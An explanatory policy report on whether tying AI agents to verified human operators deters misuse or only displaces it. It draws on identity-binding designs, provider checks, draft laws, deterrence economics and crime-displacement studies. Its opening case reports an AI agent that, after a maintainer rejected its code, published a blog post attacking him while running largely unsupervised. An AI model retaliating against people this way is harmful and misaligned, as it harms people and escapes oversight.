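# Does tying AI agents to verified humans deter misuse or only move it elsewhere?

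## What it means to tie an AI agent to a verified human

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code. A verified-operator requirement lets an agent use a service only if someone has checked the identity of the person or organisation running the agent and linked the agent to them. During 2026, model developers, payment firms, standards bodies and several governments introduced or proposed such arrangements. Supporters expect people to misuse agents less when others can find out who they are. Doubters expect much of the misuse to continue elsewhere, through services that don't ask for identification or under other people's names.

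A case from February 2026 shows what the supporters have in mind. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language, and reviews code that strangers offer to the project. An account called crabby-rathbun offered a minor speed improvement through GitHub, which hosts the project's code. Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that the offer clearly came from an AI agent. Shambaugh closed it, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used GitHub activity data to work out that the agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, had been active for 59 hours without a break and had published the 1,100-word post eight hours in. Although he could trace the agent's activity hour by hour, he had no way to find out who ran it.

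The person behind the agent came forward in mid-February, but only anonymously, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. Its operator had switched between models from several companies, so, as Shambaugh reports, no single company knew everything it was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared.

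It remains uncertain what happened in this case, and what we can conclude from it depends partly on that. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or review, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The operator's account cannot be verified. In all three scenarios the victim had nobody to hold to account, which is why Shambaugh called for rules on operator liability and traceable ownership. In the most likely scenario, though, the operator was careless rather than malicious, and it is unclear whether having their name on file would have made them more careful.

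### Operator and binding

The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and directs it. Several other parties usually influence what the agent does. Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance* describes a typical arrangement in which one company provides the model, another provides the tools, and a third manages the environment where the agent works, which makes it hard to say who is legally responsible when something goes wrong. A verified-operator requirement focuses on the operator.

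Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Binding Agent ID* that treating AI agents as tools of a particular human or organisation is practicable at present, while making agents bear liability themselves is not. Their reasons are that an AI system has no legal personality and that the law of agency attributes an agent's acts to its principal.

Binding is the technical and legal link between an agent and its verified operator. The usual technical link is weak. Most software identifies itself to a service with a key, a secret string of characters that works like a password. Lin and colleagues point out that a key proves only that someone has it, not who they are. Many organisations also don't give each agent its own key. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, 45.6% run them on shared keys, and the rest use credentials made for human staff.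 A firm that finds damage in its systems may then be unable to tell which agent caused it, let alone which employee started the agent.

The design that Lin and colleagues propose shows how much a stronger link has to contain:

- The owner stores a biometric template, such as a face or fingerprint record, in the agent's configuration, and the agent checks whoever tries to operate it against that template.
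- The owner passes an identity check and registers on a blockchain, a shared ledger that resists later alteration. A second entry there ties the agent to the owner.
- When the agent deals with a third party, it presents a cryptographic proof that the code now running matches the registered code and that the registered owner activated it. A separate credential lists what the owner has permitted.

The proof in the last step is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Lin and colleagues built a prototype in which verification takes milliseconds, so speed is not the main obstacle. The proof has no effect unless a service requires it, and an owner who has passed every step can still give the agent reckless instructions.

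The law on tying agents to humans is less settled than the technology. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, describes a US case in which an online marketplace won a preliminary injunction against an AI agent. The court rejected, at that stage, the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter a platform. The injunction is on hold pending an appeal. If the court's reasoning is upheld, even a fully documented link to a human customer would not by itself entitle an agent to use the site.

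### Four things a check can establish

The term "verified human" may mean any of four things, which are established by different methods and have different uses.

| Fact | A method that can establish it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A human exists | A camera test that a living person is present | The same person may pass it many times |
| The human is distinct from other users | A credential that each person can obtain only once | Nobody need learn who the person is |
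| Who the human is in law | A government photo ID compared with a selfie | Somebody else may use the account afterwards |
| The human authorised this action | A fingerprint or signature for each step | Nobody may have recorded whose fingerprint it is |

World, an identity network co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, issues a credential called World ID to people who prove that they are unique humans. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, a set of tools that lets people delegate their World ID to an agent. Unchained's *World Expands AgentKit* describes a demonstration in which agents found an online shop, applied a discount and ordered from a stock of 500 promotional hats, with a limit of one per verified human. Buyers in four countries claimed all 500, and creating more agents did not entitle a person to more hats.

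The shop thus learned that a human was behind each order and that no human was behind more than one. It didn't need the buyers' names, and the system doesn't provide them. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a proof that a unique real person backs the agent without revealing who that person is. The credential also didn't show that the buyer had approved a particular order. AgentKit works with x402, a payment standard built so that agents can pay without a human approving each step. This is enough for rationing hats. But if one of the agents had defamed somebody, the victim would have known that exactly one human was responsible without knowing whom to sue.

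A passport check gives a service a legal name, but it happens only once, so the service has to assume that the same person is still giving the orders for every later action. Some firms try to close this gap by checking again when the agent acts. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Token introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents, while Proof, an identity company, was developing signed authorisation.

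Authorisation is the hardest of the four facts to establish when software acts on its own, because agents are meant to spare their operators from approving each step. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog often, and answered its questions with lines such as "respond how you want". A complete log of those messages would show only that the operator authorised the agent to reply to critics, and a court would have to decide whether that general permission covered the attack on Shambaugh.

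### Where the check sits

Whoever carries out the check and keeps the result determines which conduct the checker can see. The model's supplier is the obvious candidate because most agents send it a stream of requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now asks some users for a physical government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* limits this to "a few use cases", and prompts may appear when a user tries to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images. Organisations supply a registration number as well as a person's ID. An operator who never triggers a prompt can run an agent on Claude without showing any document.

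OpenAI's rules, as of October 2026, are also selective. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires business checks, identity checks or both before a customer can use certain products and models, and it allows each individual to verify only one account or organisation. That limit appears to have tightened, since a customer complained in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on the company's forum, about an earlier rule that allowed one verification per ID every 90 days. A customer who fails the check keeps their existing access but cannot use the newer or more sensitive features. OpenAI has also required a physical login key for its most advanced cyber models since 1 September 2026, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*.

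The matplotlib case shows a weakness in identity checks by model companies. If an operator spreads one agent's work over several companies, each sees only part of it, and a company may have the operator's name without seeing the harm. By contrast, the agent both submitted its code and responded to the rejection on GitHub.

A platform on which agents act can observe harmful conduct directly, but it usually knows less about the person behind it. AgentKit is one attempt to supply information about that person. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World extended its proof-of-human tools to banks in October 2026. Other tools identify only the software. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, attaches a cryptographic signature to every request it sends to a website, which lets the site confirm that the request came from that agent. The signature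 carries no information about the customer who gave the agent its task, so the site would have to ask OpenAI who that was.

Payment firms take a third approach, drawing on their long experience with know-your-customer rules, which require a business to establish who its customers are before serving them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) adapts the idea under the name "Know Your Agent". A firm would ask who operates an agent and which legal person ultimately stands behind it. Separately, it would ask what the agent is permitted to do and who can stop it or reverse its actions. In September 2026, Proof and Superfluid Finance were testing a way for agents to present a reusable identity credential when they propose a transaction (Jadhav, 2026, *Proof, Superfluid test reusable identity for AI-agent wallet*). Such checks are fairly well suited to fraud and theft, but they do nothing about an agent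 that publishes an attack on a free blog, because no payment takes place.

Finally, the state can keep the register. A draft plan in Estonia would create an "agent code" linked to a person and stored in a shared register, so that authorities could see whom an agent acts for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government has narrowed the plan so that at first only individuals could register, with one agent each. Experts warned that the scheme could create security risks and miss its goals. Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026) reports that China published a national standard in June 2026 that gives agents digital IDs. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes an identity layer in China that splits the record between two state bodies.

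### Standards and law in late 2026

The standards bodies are still at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asked the public about two of the central problems: how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, and how to trace an agent's actions back to a human authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows that the project was still collecting comments in mid-November ("SI", for super intelligence, has replaced "AI" in the project's name).

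Booth and colleagues limit the first phase of the NIST project to agents inside enterprises, where the organisation controls both the agents and the systems they reach. An employer already knows who its staff are. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources. MJ Rathbun was an external agent from an unknown source, so even a finished guide with this scope would not have covered it.

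*Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the product of an international scientific exchange on AI safety, goes further in principle. Its companion report on agents includes a principle of "traceable identity", meaning that it should be possible to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Agents would have unique identifiers, and their credentials would expire and cover only stated purposes. An agent could not pass its credentials to another agent on its own initiative. The report notes that lasting credentials for every agent are unworkable because systems increasingly create, copy and destroy short-lived agents in rapid succession. It also leaves organisations to decide what happens to a credential when an agent outlives the session in which a user authorised it.

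No enacted law appears to make a tie to a verified human a general condition of running an agent. Forkast reports that, as of 2026, no country had a comprehensive statute on agents, only a patchwork of obligations. The Estonian text is a draft. In the United States, Sen. Warner's office (2026) released a discussion draft of an AI Agent Act on 29 June, which would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's outline of the bill (2026), the companies providing agents would register and certify that they meet duties on privacy, data use and security. The registry would therefore show the public which firm supplied an agent, but not who was running it. The US government also lacks a unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own agents, the intelligence official Doug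 Cossa said in August, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

For now, most of the pressure to identify operators comes from companies' own terms of service, and an operator who dislikes one company's terms can consider another company's.

### The argument in six premises

The argument for requiring a verified operator is that people will take more care over what an AI agent does if they expect others to trace its conduct to them. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists deterring hackers among the expected benefits of Anthropic's checks. It also warns that users might move to providers that don't ask for ID, or run their own models. Whether the benefit outweighs this movement depends on six premises.

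1. **The check is really carried out.** A service may have a rule and apply it to few customers, or accept documents that a careful clerk would reject.
2. **Further identities are costly.** A ban means little to an operator who can open another account the same afternoon. The hat sale met this condition for one shop, because a second agent brought no second credential.
3. **The person named is the person in control.** The name on file may belong to someone who rented out an account or lost it to a thief. An outsider may also have taken over the agent while its rightful operator was asleep.
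4. **People behave better when others can name them.** This is a claim about human conduct, and it assumes that operators think about consequences before the harm occurs. MJ Rathbun's operator described their own part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision".
5. **Those who refuse the check have no route nearly as good.** The alternative need not match the best model available. It only has to be good enough for the misuse in question.
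6. **Naming someone leads to consequences, even when agents act in great numbers.** Somebody has to notice the harm, obtain the name and think the case worth pursuing. Shambaugh imagines one person with a hundred agents defaming thousands of people, and each of those victims would need an answer.

The first three premises concern whether the record points to the right person, and modest failures in each add up. If each held for four misusers in five, independently of the others, the record would be right for about half of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). But the failures are unlikely to be independent. A fraudster prepared to buy an account will probably also look for the service with the laxest check, so the failures should be concentrated among the most determined operators, while the record may nearly always be correct for careless ones. MJ Rathbun's operator is hard to place on this scale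 from careless to determined, because they gave the agent separate accounts and divided its work among several model companies, but then voluntarily came forward without giving their name.

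## Deterrence, exclusion and displacement, and how to tell them apart

Suppose a service starts checking the identity of everyone who runs an agent on it, and reports of misuse fall by more than half. Some operators may have been deterred, meaning that they passed the check and then behaved better because they expected to be identified and penalized. Others may have been excluded from the service because they had no document that would get them through the check. Others may have been displaced, meaning that they took their agents to a service that doesn't check identity, where the misuse continues.

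If 600 incidents a month disappear from a service's logs, the service cannot tell from them whether the operators gave up, failed to get in or went to a competitor. These effects can also occur together, since a fraudster who fails the check at one service may well try the next.

The difference affects what a rule should require. Deterrence needs a name that someone can use to hold the operator responsible. Exclusion can work without a name. For example, an anonymous credential limited to one per person stops an operator from opening fifty accounts. If most of the misuse has moved, honest users bear the burden of the check while the misuse still harms people elsewhere.

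### Where misuse can go

Misuse can move to another place, as when an operator rejected by one model company signs up with another. It can continue by another method, such as renting an account from someone who has passed the check. It can shift to another target: an agent that can no longer reach a bank's customers may target a small shop's customers instead. It can also pass to another offender, when a ban removes one person but leaves a profitable opportunity for someone else. Criminologists also look for changes in the timing and type of offence. Misuse of agents might, for example, surge just before a rule takes effect.

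A preventive measure can also have the opposite effect to displacement, an unexpected fall in crimes it did not target. Clarke and Weisburd call this "diffusion of benefits" in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* and give two reasons for it. Offenders are unsure how far the increased risk extends, and they overestimate how much less rewarding the crime has become. An operator who hears that one company now checks passports might assume that its rivals do too and avoid them all.

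### The operator's choice as a formula

In the economic theory of crime, which goes back to a 1968 article by Gary Becker, an offender weighs the return from a crime against the risk of capture and the penalty. An operator considering misuse under a verified-operator requirement has three options: use the verified service, use a route without a check, or do nothing, which is worth zero. Six quantities determine the choice:

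- g is the gain from misuse on the verified service. For a fraudster it is money, and for a harasser it may be satisfaction.
- c is the cost of verified access, such as the time the check takes or the price of a bought identity. For someone who cannot get through at any price, c is in effect infinite, and this is how exclusion enters the formula.
- p is the chance of punishment as the operator judges it, which combines the chances of every step from detection to penalty.
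- F is the penalty, including a lost account or reputation as well as any fine or prison sentence.
- d is the share of the gain lost by moving, between 0 and 1. A weaker model or a smaller pool of victims makes d larger.
- c' is the cost of the unverified route, including any risk of punishment there.

Misuse on the verified service pays g - c - pF, and misuse on the unverified route pays (1 - d)g - c'. The misuse stays where it is if

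g - c - pF > 0 and g - c - pF > (1 - d)g - c'.

Rearranging makes this easier to read. The first inequality becomes c + pF < g. Subtracting g from both sides of the second and changing signs gives c + pF < dg + c'. So c + pF is the price of staying and dg + c' is the price of moving, and the operator takes the cheaper route as long as it costs less than g:

- Misuse stays if the price of staying is below both g and the price of moving.
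- It moves if the price of moving is below g and no higher than the price of staying.
- It stops if neither price is below g.

Suppose an operator stands to gain 100, verified access costs 5, and the operator sees a 10% chance of a penalty of 300. Staying then costs 5 + 30 = 35. Moving would lose a fifth of the gain and cost another 10, for a total of 30, so the operator moves and still clears 70. Doubling the penalty raises the cost of staying to 65 but has no effect, because the operator has already left. To make this operator stop, the unverified route would have to lose 90% of the gain, or cost 80 instead of 10. A service that checks its own customers can raise the cost of verified access (c) and the chance of a penalty (p), but it usually has little influence over the share of the gain lost by moving (d) or the cost of the unverified route (c').

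The same rule will affect people differently. An operator who stood to gain only 10 would stop, because moving would cost 2 + 10 = 12. This is one reason to expect a check to discourage casual misuse more than organised fraud.

The formula fits careless operators badly. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, may never have considered what they would gain from the attack. Such a person chooses how closely to supervise the agent, and a higher pF could make them supervise it more carefully without driving them elsewhere.

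### Counting what moved

The displacement share is the rise in misuse elsewhere divided by the fall where the rule applies. If misuse on a service falls from 1,000 incidents a month to 400 after the rule takes effect, and 450 additional incidents a month appear elsewhere, the displacement share is 450 / 600 = 0.75. The net fall is 150 incidents a month, or 15% of the service's original number.

Incidents may not be equally harmful, though. If each displaced incident does 0.6 times the harm of an original one, perhaps because the operators now use weaker models, the 450 do as much harm as 270 of the originals. Total harm is then 400 + 270 = 670, against 1,000 before, which is a net fall of 33%, whereas the service would report a fall of 60%.

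The net fall in harm equals the fall on the service multiplied by (1 - displacement share × relative harm). Here that is 0.60 × (1 - 0.75 × 0.6) = 0.33. If each displaced incident did 1.5 times the original harm, total harm would rise by 7.5%, even with fewer incidents.

*The Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment* reports that foot patrols in the summer of 2009 prevented 90 violent crimes in the target areas, while the streets immediately around them had 37 more violent crimes. That is a displacement share of about 0.41 and a net reduction of 53 crimes.

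### What criminologists have found on the street

Philadelphia's result is unusual in showing clear displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means measures such as locks, cameras and access controls that make a particular crime harder or riskier. In 102 evaluations they found more than 570 separate examinations of whether crime had moved. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type:

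| What might change | Examinations | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement is no more common than diffusion in the often-cited bottom row, but that balance depends on the examinations of place. In the other 300 examinations, displacement appeared 28% of the time and diffusion 17%. These less favourable figures may be the better guide to agents, because an online service has no surrounding streets for benefits to spread into.

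The percentages are still rough because they rest on two reviewers' judgments of whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating them as a general guide. They also measure how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved. Only 13 of the evaluations had enough data to estimate the amount, and in those the crime displaced to other places tended to be less than the crime prevented.

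Later reviews of policing had similar findings. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, combined 16 studies and found significant reductions in crime in the targeted areas. Changes nearby were not significant overall but tended towards diffusion (less crime nearby) rather than displacement (more crime nearby). Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, covered 65 studies of extra policing in high-crime places. Of 40 tests for effects nearby, 29 leaned towards diffusion and 11 towards displacement. The average effect nearby was small but beneficial, at 0.086 standard deviations, compared with 0.132 in the targeted places.

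Most of those tests covered only the immediately surrounding area. Braga and colleagues acknowledge that crime that scattered widely or changed form could go undetected amid ordinary variation.

A much larger experiment gives more reason for doubt. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) worked with the city of Bogotá to randomly assign 1,919 street segments to doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. The programme lasted eight months, and they tracked crime on a further 77,848 segments within 250 metres. They estimate that it prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets, while crime in the city as a whole rose by about 800, or 2%, though the range of uncertainty around the citywide figure includes zero. In the 2021 journal version, they rule out a total reduction of more than 2%.

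Blattman and colleagues estimate a net change of 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them is. Their explanation is that a thief who finds police on one street still wants money and goes to another, whereas someone who avoids a fight may have no reason to start one later. Braga and colleagues object that the Bogotá data mixed some violent crimes with property crimes and that treated and untreated streets were close enough to affect each other. The explanation still matches the formula and, applied to agents, implies that fraud will move elsewhere more readily than an attack written in a moment of irritation.

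### A Swedish identity rule

The closest offline parallel to a verified-operator requirement in this literature is a Swedish identification rule for cheques. In the 1960s, Swedish banks reimbursed shops for forged cheques of less than 300 kronor even if the shop had not asked for identification, so shops had no reason to check. After the guarantee ended on 1 July 1971 and customers had to show identification, reported cheque crimes fell by 87%, from 39,337 in 1970 to 4,926 in 1973 (Knutsson and Kuhlhorn, 1981, *Macro-measures against Crime*).

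Many observers had feared that the forgers would turn to more serious crimes, and some feared more robberies. Knutsson and Kuhlhorn followed forgers caught in Stockholm in 1970 and compared them with forgers caught in 1975 and with people convicted of theft in both years. None of the 1970 forgers was convicted of robbery in the following two years, and the study found no sign of a systematic switch to other crimes. About half of the forgers in the two groups injected drugs, so they presumably still needed money.

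This evidence is encouraging for identity checks, with some reservations. The guarantee ended on the same day the identity checks began, which gave shops their own reason to refuse doubtful cheques. Cheques also virtually disappeared from shops for some years, so part of the fall in forgery came with a loss of legitimate use. The follow-up relied on convictions, so it would have missed forgers who switched to other crimes without being caught.

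The Swedish case looks more like exclusion than deterrence, because making stolen cheques hard to use seems to be what worked. Even before 1971, the police solved over half of cheque crimes and the courts sentenced most of the relatively active forgers, yet the number of offences roughly quadrupled in five years. The percentage of crimes solved may overstate the risk to any one forger, because a single fingerprint could solve all the offences committed with one chequebook.

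### Being caught and being punished

The formula multiplies p by F, so a calculating offender should respond equally to a doubling of either, but real offenders don't appear to. In *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes from his reviews of the evidence that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more effectively than the severity of punishment.

He relies on five studies that he considers convincing:

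- In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.
- In California, people with two convictions that counted towards a very long third sentence had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.
- Individual crime histories from Florida showed no clear drop in offending at 18, when adult penalties begin.
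- In a national survey, young men who reached adult age thought jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points more likely, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

Part of the reason may be that arrest can harm offenders however light the sentence is. Nagin points to censure by friends and family and to lost social and economic standing. This favours identity rules, since they mainly raise the chance of being identified. But he adds that the certainty of being caught deters only if something unpleasant follows. A name that stays in a company's files and never reaches a victim or a court would not meet that condition.

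Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021) come closer to isolating the effect of identification in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, which uses a large expansion of Denmark's DNA database. Registration reduced reoffending within a year by up to 42%, and they estimate that a 1% higher probability of detection reduces crime by more than 2%. This is strong evidence for deterrence because registration mainly made offenders easier to identify and left them able to commit the same offence again.

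The DNA database finding may carry over only partly to agents. The people in the database were known offenders who could not easily avoid being identified by their DNA, and the police had an ongoing interest in matching it. An agent's operator can use somebody else's account, and the company that holds the account holder's name may have little interest in looking it up.

### Why moving may be easier online

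According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether crime moves depends on the offender's motivation, their familiarity with the alternatives and how many opportunities are within reach. Burglars tend to work in areas they know, and street dealers avoid corners that rivals control. Such obstacles are much weaker online, where an operator can find another service with a search and may be able to switch an agent to a different model by changing a setting. In the formula, c' is low, so the outcome depends largely on d, the loss from using a worse alternative.

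Online shutdowns have had mixed results. In 2013, police closed Silk Road, which had a near-monopoly among anonymous online markets for illegal goods. According to *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019), many more such markets then rose to prominence, some in less than a month, and adopted stronger encryption and new ways of holding payments. Sellers and buyers thus moved to other sites and changed how they traded.

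Customers of booters were less persistent. These websites sell attacks that flood a target with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) tracks visits after police seized a number of booters' web addresses. Visits to the seized addresses fell from 20,000–25,000 a day to about 2,500 within two weeks. Replacement addresses settled at roughly 5,000 visits a day, which gives a displacement share of 0.22 to 0.29. By the end of the study, all the addresses together drew only about 4,000 visits a day. Possible reasons include expired addresses and users who never noticed the new ones announced in chat channels. Small inconveniences may therefore matter even online, although the displacement share counts visits rather than attacks and leaves out customers who switched to another seller.

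Researchers can also miss displacement if they watch the wrong site, or think it permanent if they stop watching after a few weeks. When an internet provider blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum associated with harassment, in August 2022, the forum's users quickly moved to the messaging service Telegram. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that activity on Telegram sometimes exceeded activity on the forum, then gradually declined as users went back to the forum when it became available. There was little sign that users moved to a rival forum.

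These were all attempts to close a service. An identity check leaves the service open and does not restrict its competitors, which may be legal, well advertised and easy to use. Displacement could therefore be greater than it was for the booters. But someone who can pass the check has less reason to leave than someone whose service has been closed.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test needs a comparison group, because misuse rises and falls for many reasons. In Sweden, reported thefts fell in 1972 and 1973 and then rose again, which Knutsson and Kuhlhorn tentatively link to changes in drug abuse. An AI company could introduce identity checks for customers in random order and compare those who already have them with those who don't yet.

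The comparison fails if misuse moves into the comparison group. Suppose two services each have 1,000 incidents a month. One introduces checks and falls to 400, but 450 of those incidents move to the other, which rises to 1,450. Comparing the two services would then suggest that the checks prevented 1,050 incidents, more than the first service had to begin with. Blattman and colleagues addressed this problem in Bogotá by sorting untreated streets by distance from the treated ones and using unaffected streets as the comparison. For agents, a suitable comparison might be a service in another language, or a kind of misuse that the displaced operators could not easily take up.

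Researchers also have to measure misuse in the places it is likely to move to, starting before the rule takes effect. These places include competing services, accounts in other people's names on the same service, and open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's knowledge. If no company has a log of the misuse, researchers can survey victims. The Bogotá team surveyed about 24,000 residents to find crimes that nobody had reported to the police. A similar survey about scams or harassment would count the harm however the agent was run. It would also show whether people had become more willing to report misuse once they could name someone in a complaint, since a rise in reporting could make an effective rule look like a failure.

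Evaluations need to measure harm, such as money lost or days of disruption, as well as count incidents. Otherwise, replacing a hundred spam messages with one large theft would look like an improvement. The same requirements apply to evaluating older online identity rules, such as China's for .cn web addresses and Taiwan's for advertisers.

Even a test that meets all these conditions would not separate deterrence from exclusion, because the formula adds c and pF. To separate them, a service could give every new customer the same identity check. It would tell a random half that it keeps their name and will disclose it to victims with a valid legal claim, and tell the other half that it deletes the name once the check is complete. Because both groups would face the same check, any difference in their later conduct would come from the prospect of being named.

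## Know-your-customer rules in finance: whether checks are done and where the money goes

The first of the six premises is that someone actually carries out the identity check. Finance has the longest record on this. Governments began requiring banks to identify their customers in the 1980s and 1990s, and the Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) puts financial institutions' worldwide spending on anti-money-laundering at $206 billion in 2023. Regulators have fined careless banks billions of dollars. A service that asks agents' operators for ID under its own terms of service faces much less pressure to check carefully.

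### What a firm has to find out

The international rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose standards more than 180 countries have committed to follow. Before a bank opens an account for a company, it should obtain proof that the company exists, a copy of its by-laws, its registered address and the identity of its beneficial owner. The beneficial owner is the real person who owns or controls the company, not a director or shareholder who only appears on the paperwork. The bank can establish who that is from a verified copy of a government photo ID, usually a passport, or by meeting the person. Company-formation agents, called "formation firms" below to avoid confusion with AI agents, are the law firms, accountants and specialist businesses that register companies for clients. They are meant to identify the owner too. Banks and formation firms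 should both check riskier customers more closely, which regulators call the risk-based approach.

The rules focus on owners because shell companies can hold bank accounts and property without doing any real business. If nobody recorded the owner when the company was formed, an investigator who reaches it can trace the money no further.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to test whether formation firms follow the rule. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he would have to supply.

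The emails varied at random. Some consultants came from places with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Others came from countries known for corruption and worked in government procurement, or from countries associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions cited the international rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

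Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a photo ID, and 22% asked for no identification at all. To compare countries, Findley and colleagues calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer of a company without showing any ID:

| Where the formation firm is based | Approaches needed |
|---|---|
| Rich countries (members of the OECD) | 7.8 |
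| Developing countries | 12 |
| Tax havens | 25.2 |

Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered a company without ID, while 41.5% of the replies in a separate US sample did, which few people expected. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, likewise found that firms in OECD countries were significantly less compliant than those in developing countries. Cost is therefore unlikely to be what stops rich countries from getting firms to check. Several of the jurisdictions with the best compliance license and regulate the firms that set up companies, which the United States did not do.

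The results showed little sign of the risk-based approach. Firms answered suspicious consultants less often, but the replies they did send treated them much like anyone else. Based on the published counts for the international sample, firms asked for certified ID in 34% of replies to low-risk consultants, 33% of replies to corrupt-looking ones and 37% of replies to those with apparent links to terrorism. Citing the international rule made no clear difference. In the US sample, though, mentioning enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, cut offers without ID from 11.1% of approaches to 7.6%. Firms seem to have responded more to an enforcer they already feared than to being told about the rule.

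The evidence on bribes is weaker than Findley and colleagues suggest. Customers who offered extra money were asked for certified ID less often, but they were no more likely to be offered a company without having to show any ID.

The study's design limits what we can conclude from its figures. About half of the international emails and 77% of the US ones got no reply, and some firms might have stayed silent to turn away a dubious customer. To test this, Findley and colleagues asked the silent firms whether they were still in business, a harmless question, and more than 90% ignored that too. The researchers also never bought a company, so some firms might have asked for a passport later. However, a firm that asks for a passport may not notice a forged one.

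Counting emails that got no reply, 8.4% of approaches in the international sample led to an offer without ID. Emails take little effort to send, so a customer can try many firms. If firms' answers are independent of each other, a customer who writes to 50 of them has a 1 - (1 - 0.084)^50 ≈ 99% chance of at least one such offer. Halving the share of lax firms would reduce this to about 88%. Checks at most firms will stop a customer who tries once or twice, but a persistent customer needs to find just one firm that doesn't check.

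### A decade of stricter rules

Many countries tightened their laws between the first round and the second, which ran in 2020 and 2021. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report that offers without ID rose from 8.7% of approaches to 10%, while fully compliant replies fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. These figures show no clear improvement, though the researchers advise against putting much weight on the change because the two rounds used different pools of firms.

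The main reform of the decade was the public register of beneficial owners, which Britain and the European Union championed. These registers required owners to declare themselves but did not require proof, and the British one came to include an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. An agent registry that does not check what operators enter would have the same defect.

Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared the first round with a database of financial rules in 61 jurisdictions and found that the strictness of the law on paper explained about 17% of the variation in firms' compliance. The rest has other causes, such as whether anyone supervises the firms.

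### Banks

Banks face closer supervision than formation firms, so they might be expected to check customers better. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed internationally connected banks around the world to ask for corporate accounts. Because lying to a bank can be a crime, they registered real companies and had research assistants write under their own names. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that the 12 companies included some from tax havens (the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles), countries with a high risk of corruption (Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh) and low-risk countries for comparison (Australia and New Zealand). The company's stated revenue also varied between emails, from $500,000 to $30 million.

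Findley and colleagues sent more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks and found that risk had a small effect on how the banks responded, while the promised revenue had none. If banks overlooked the rules mainly out of greed, the $30 million customer should have had an easier time. The researchers think it more likely that staff follow a standard procedure whoever is asking.

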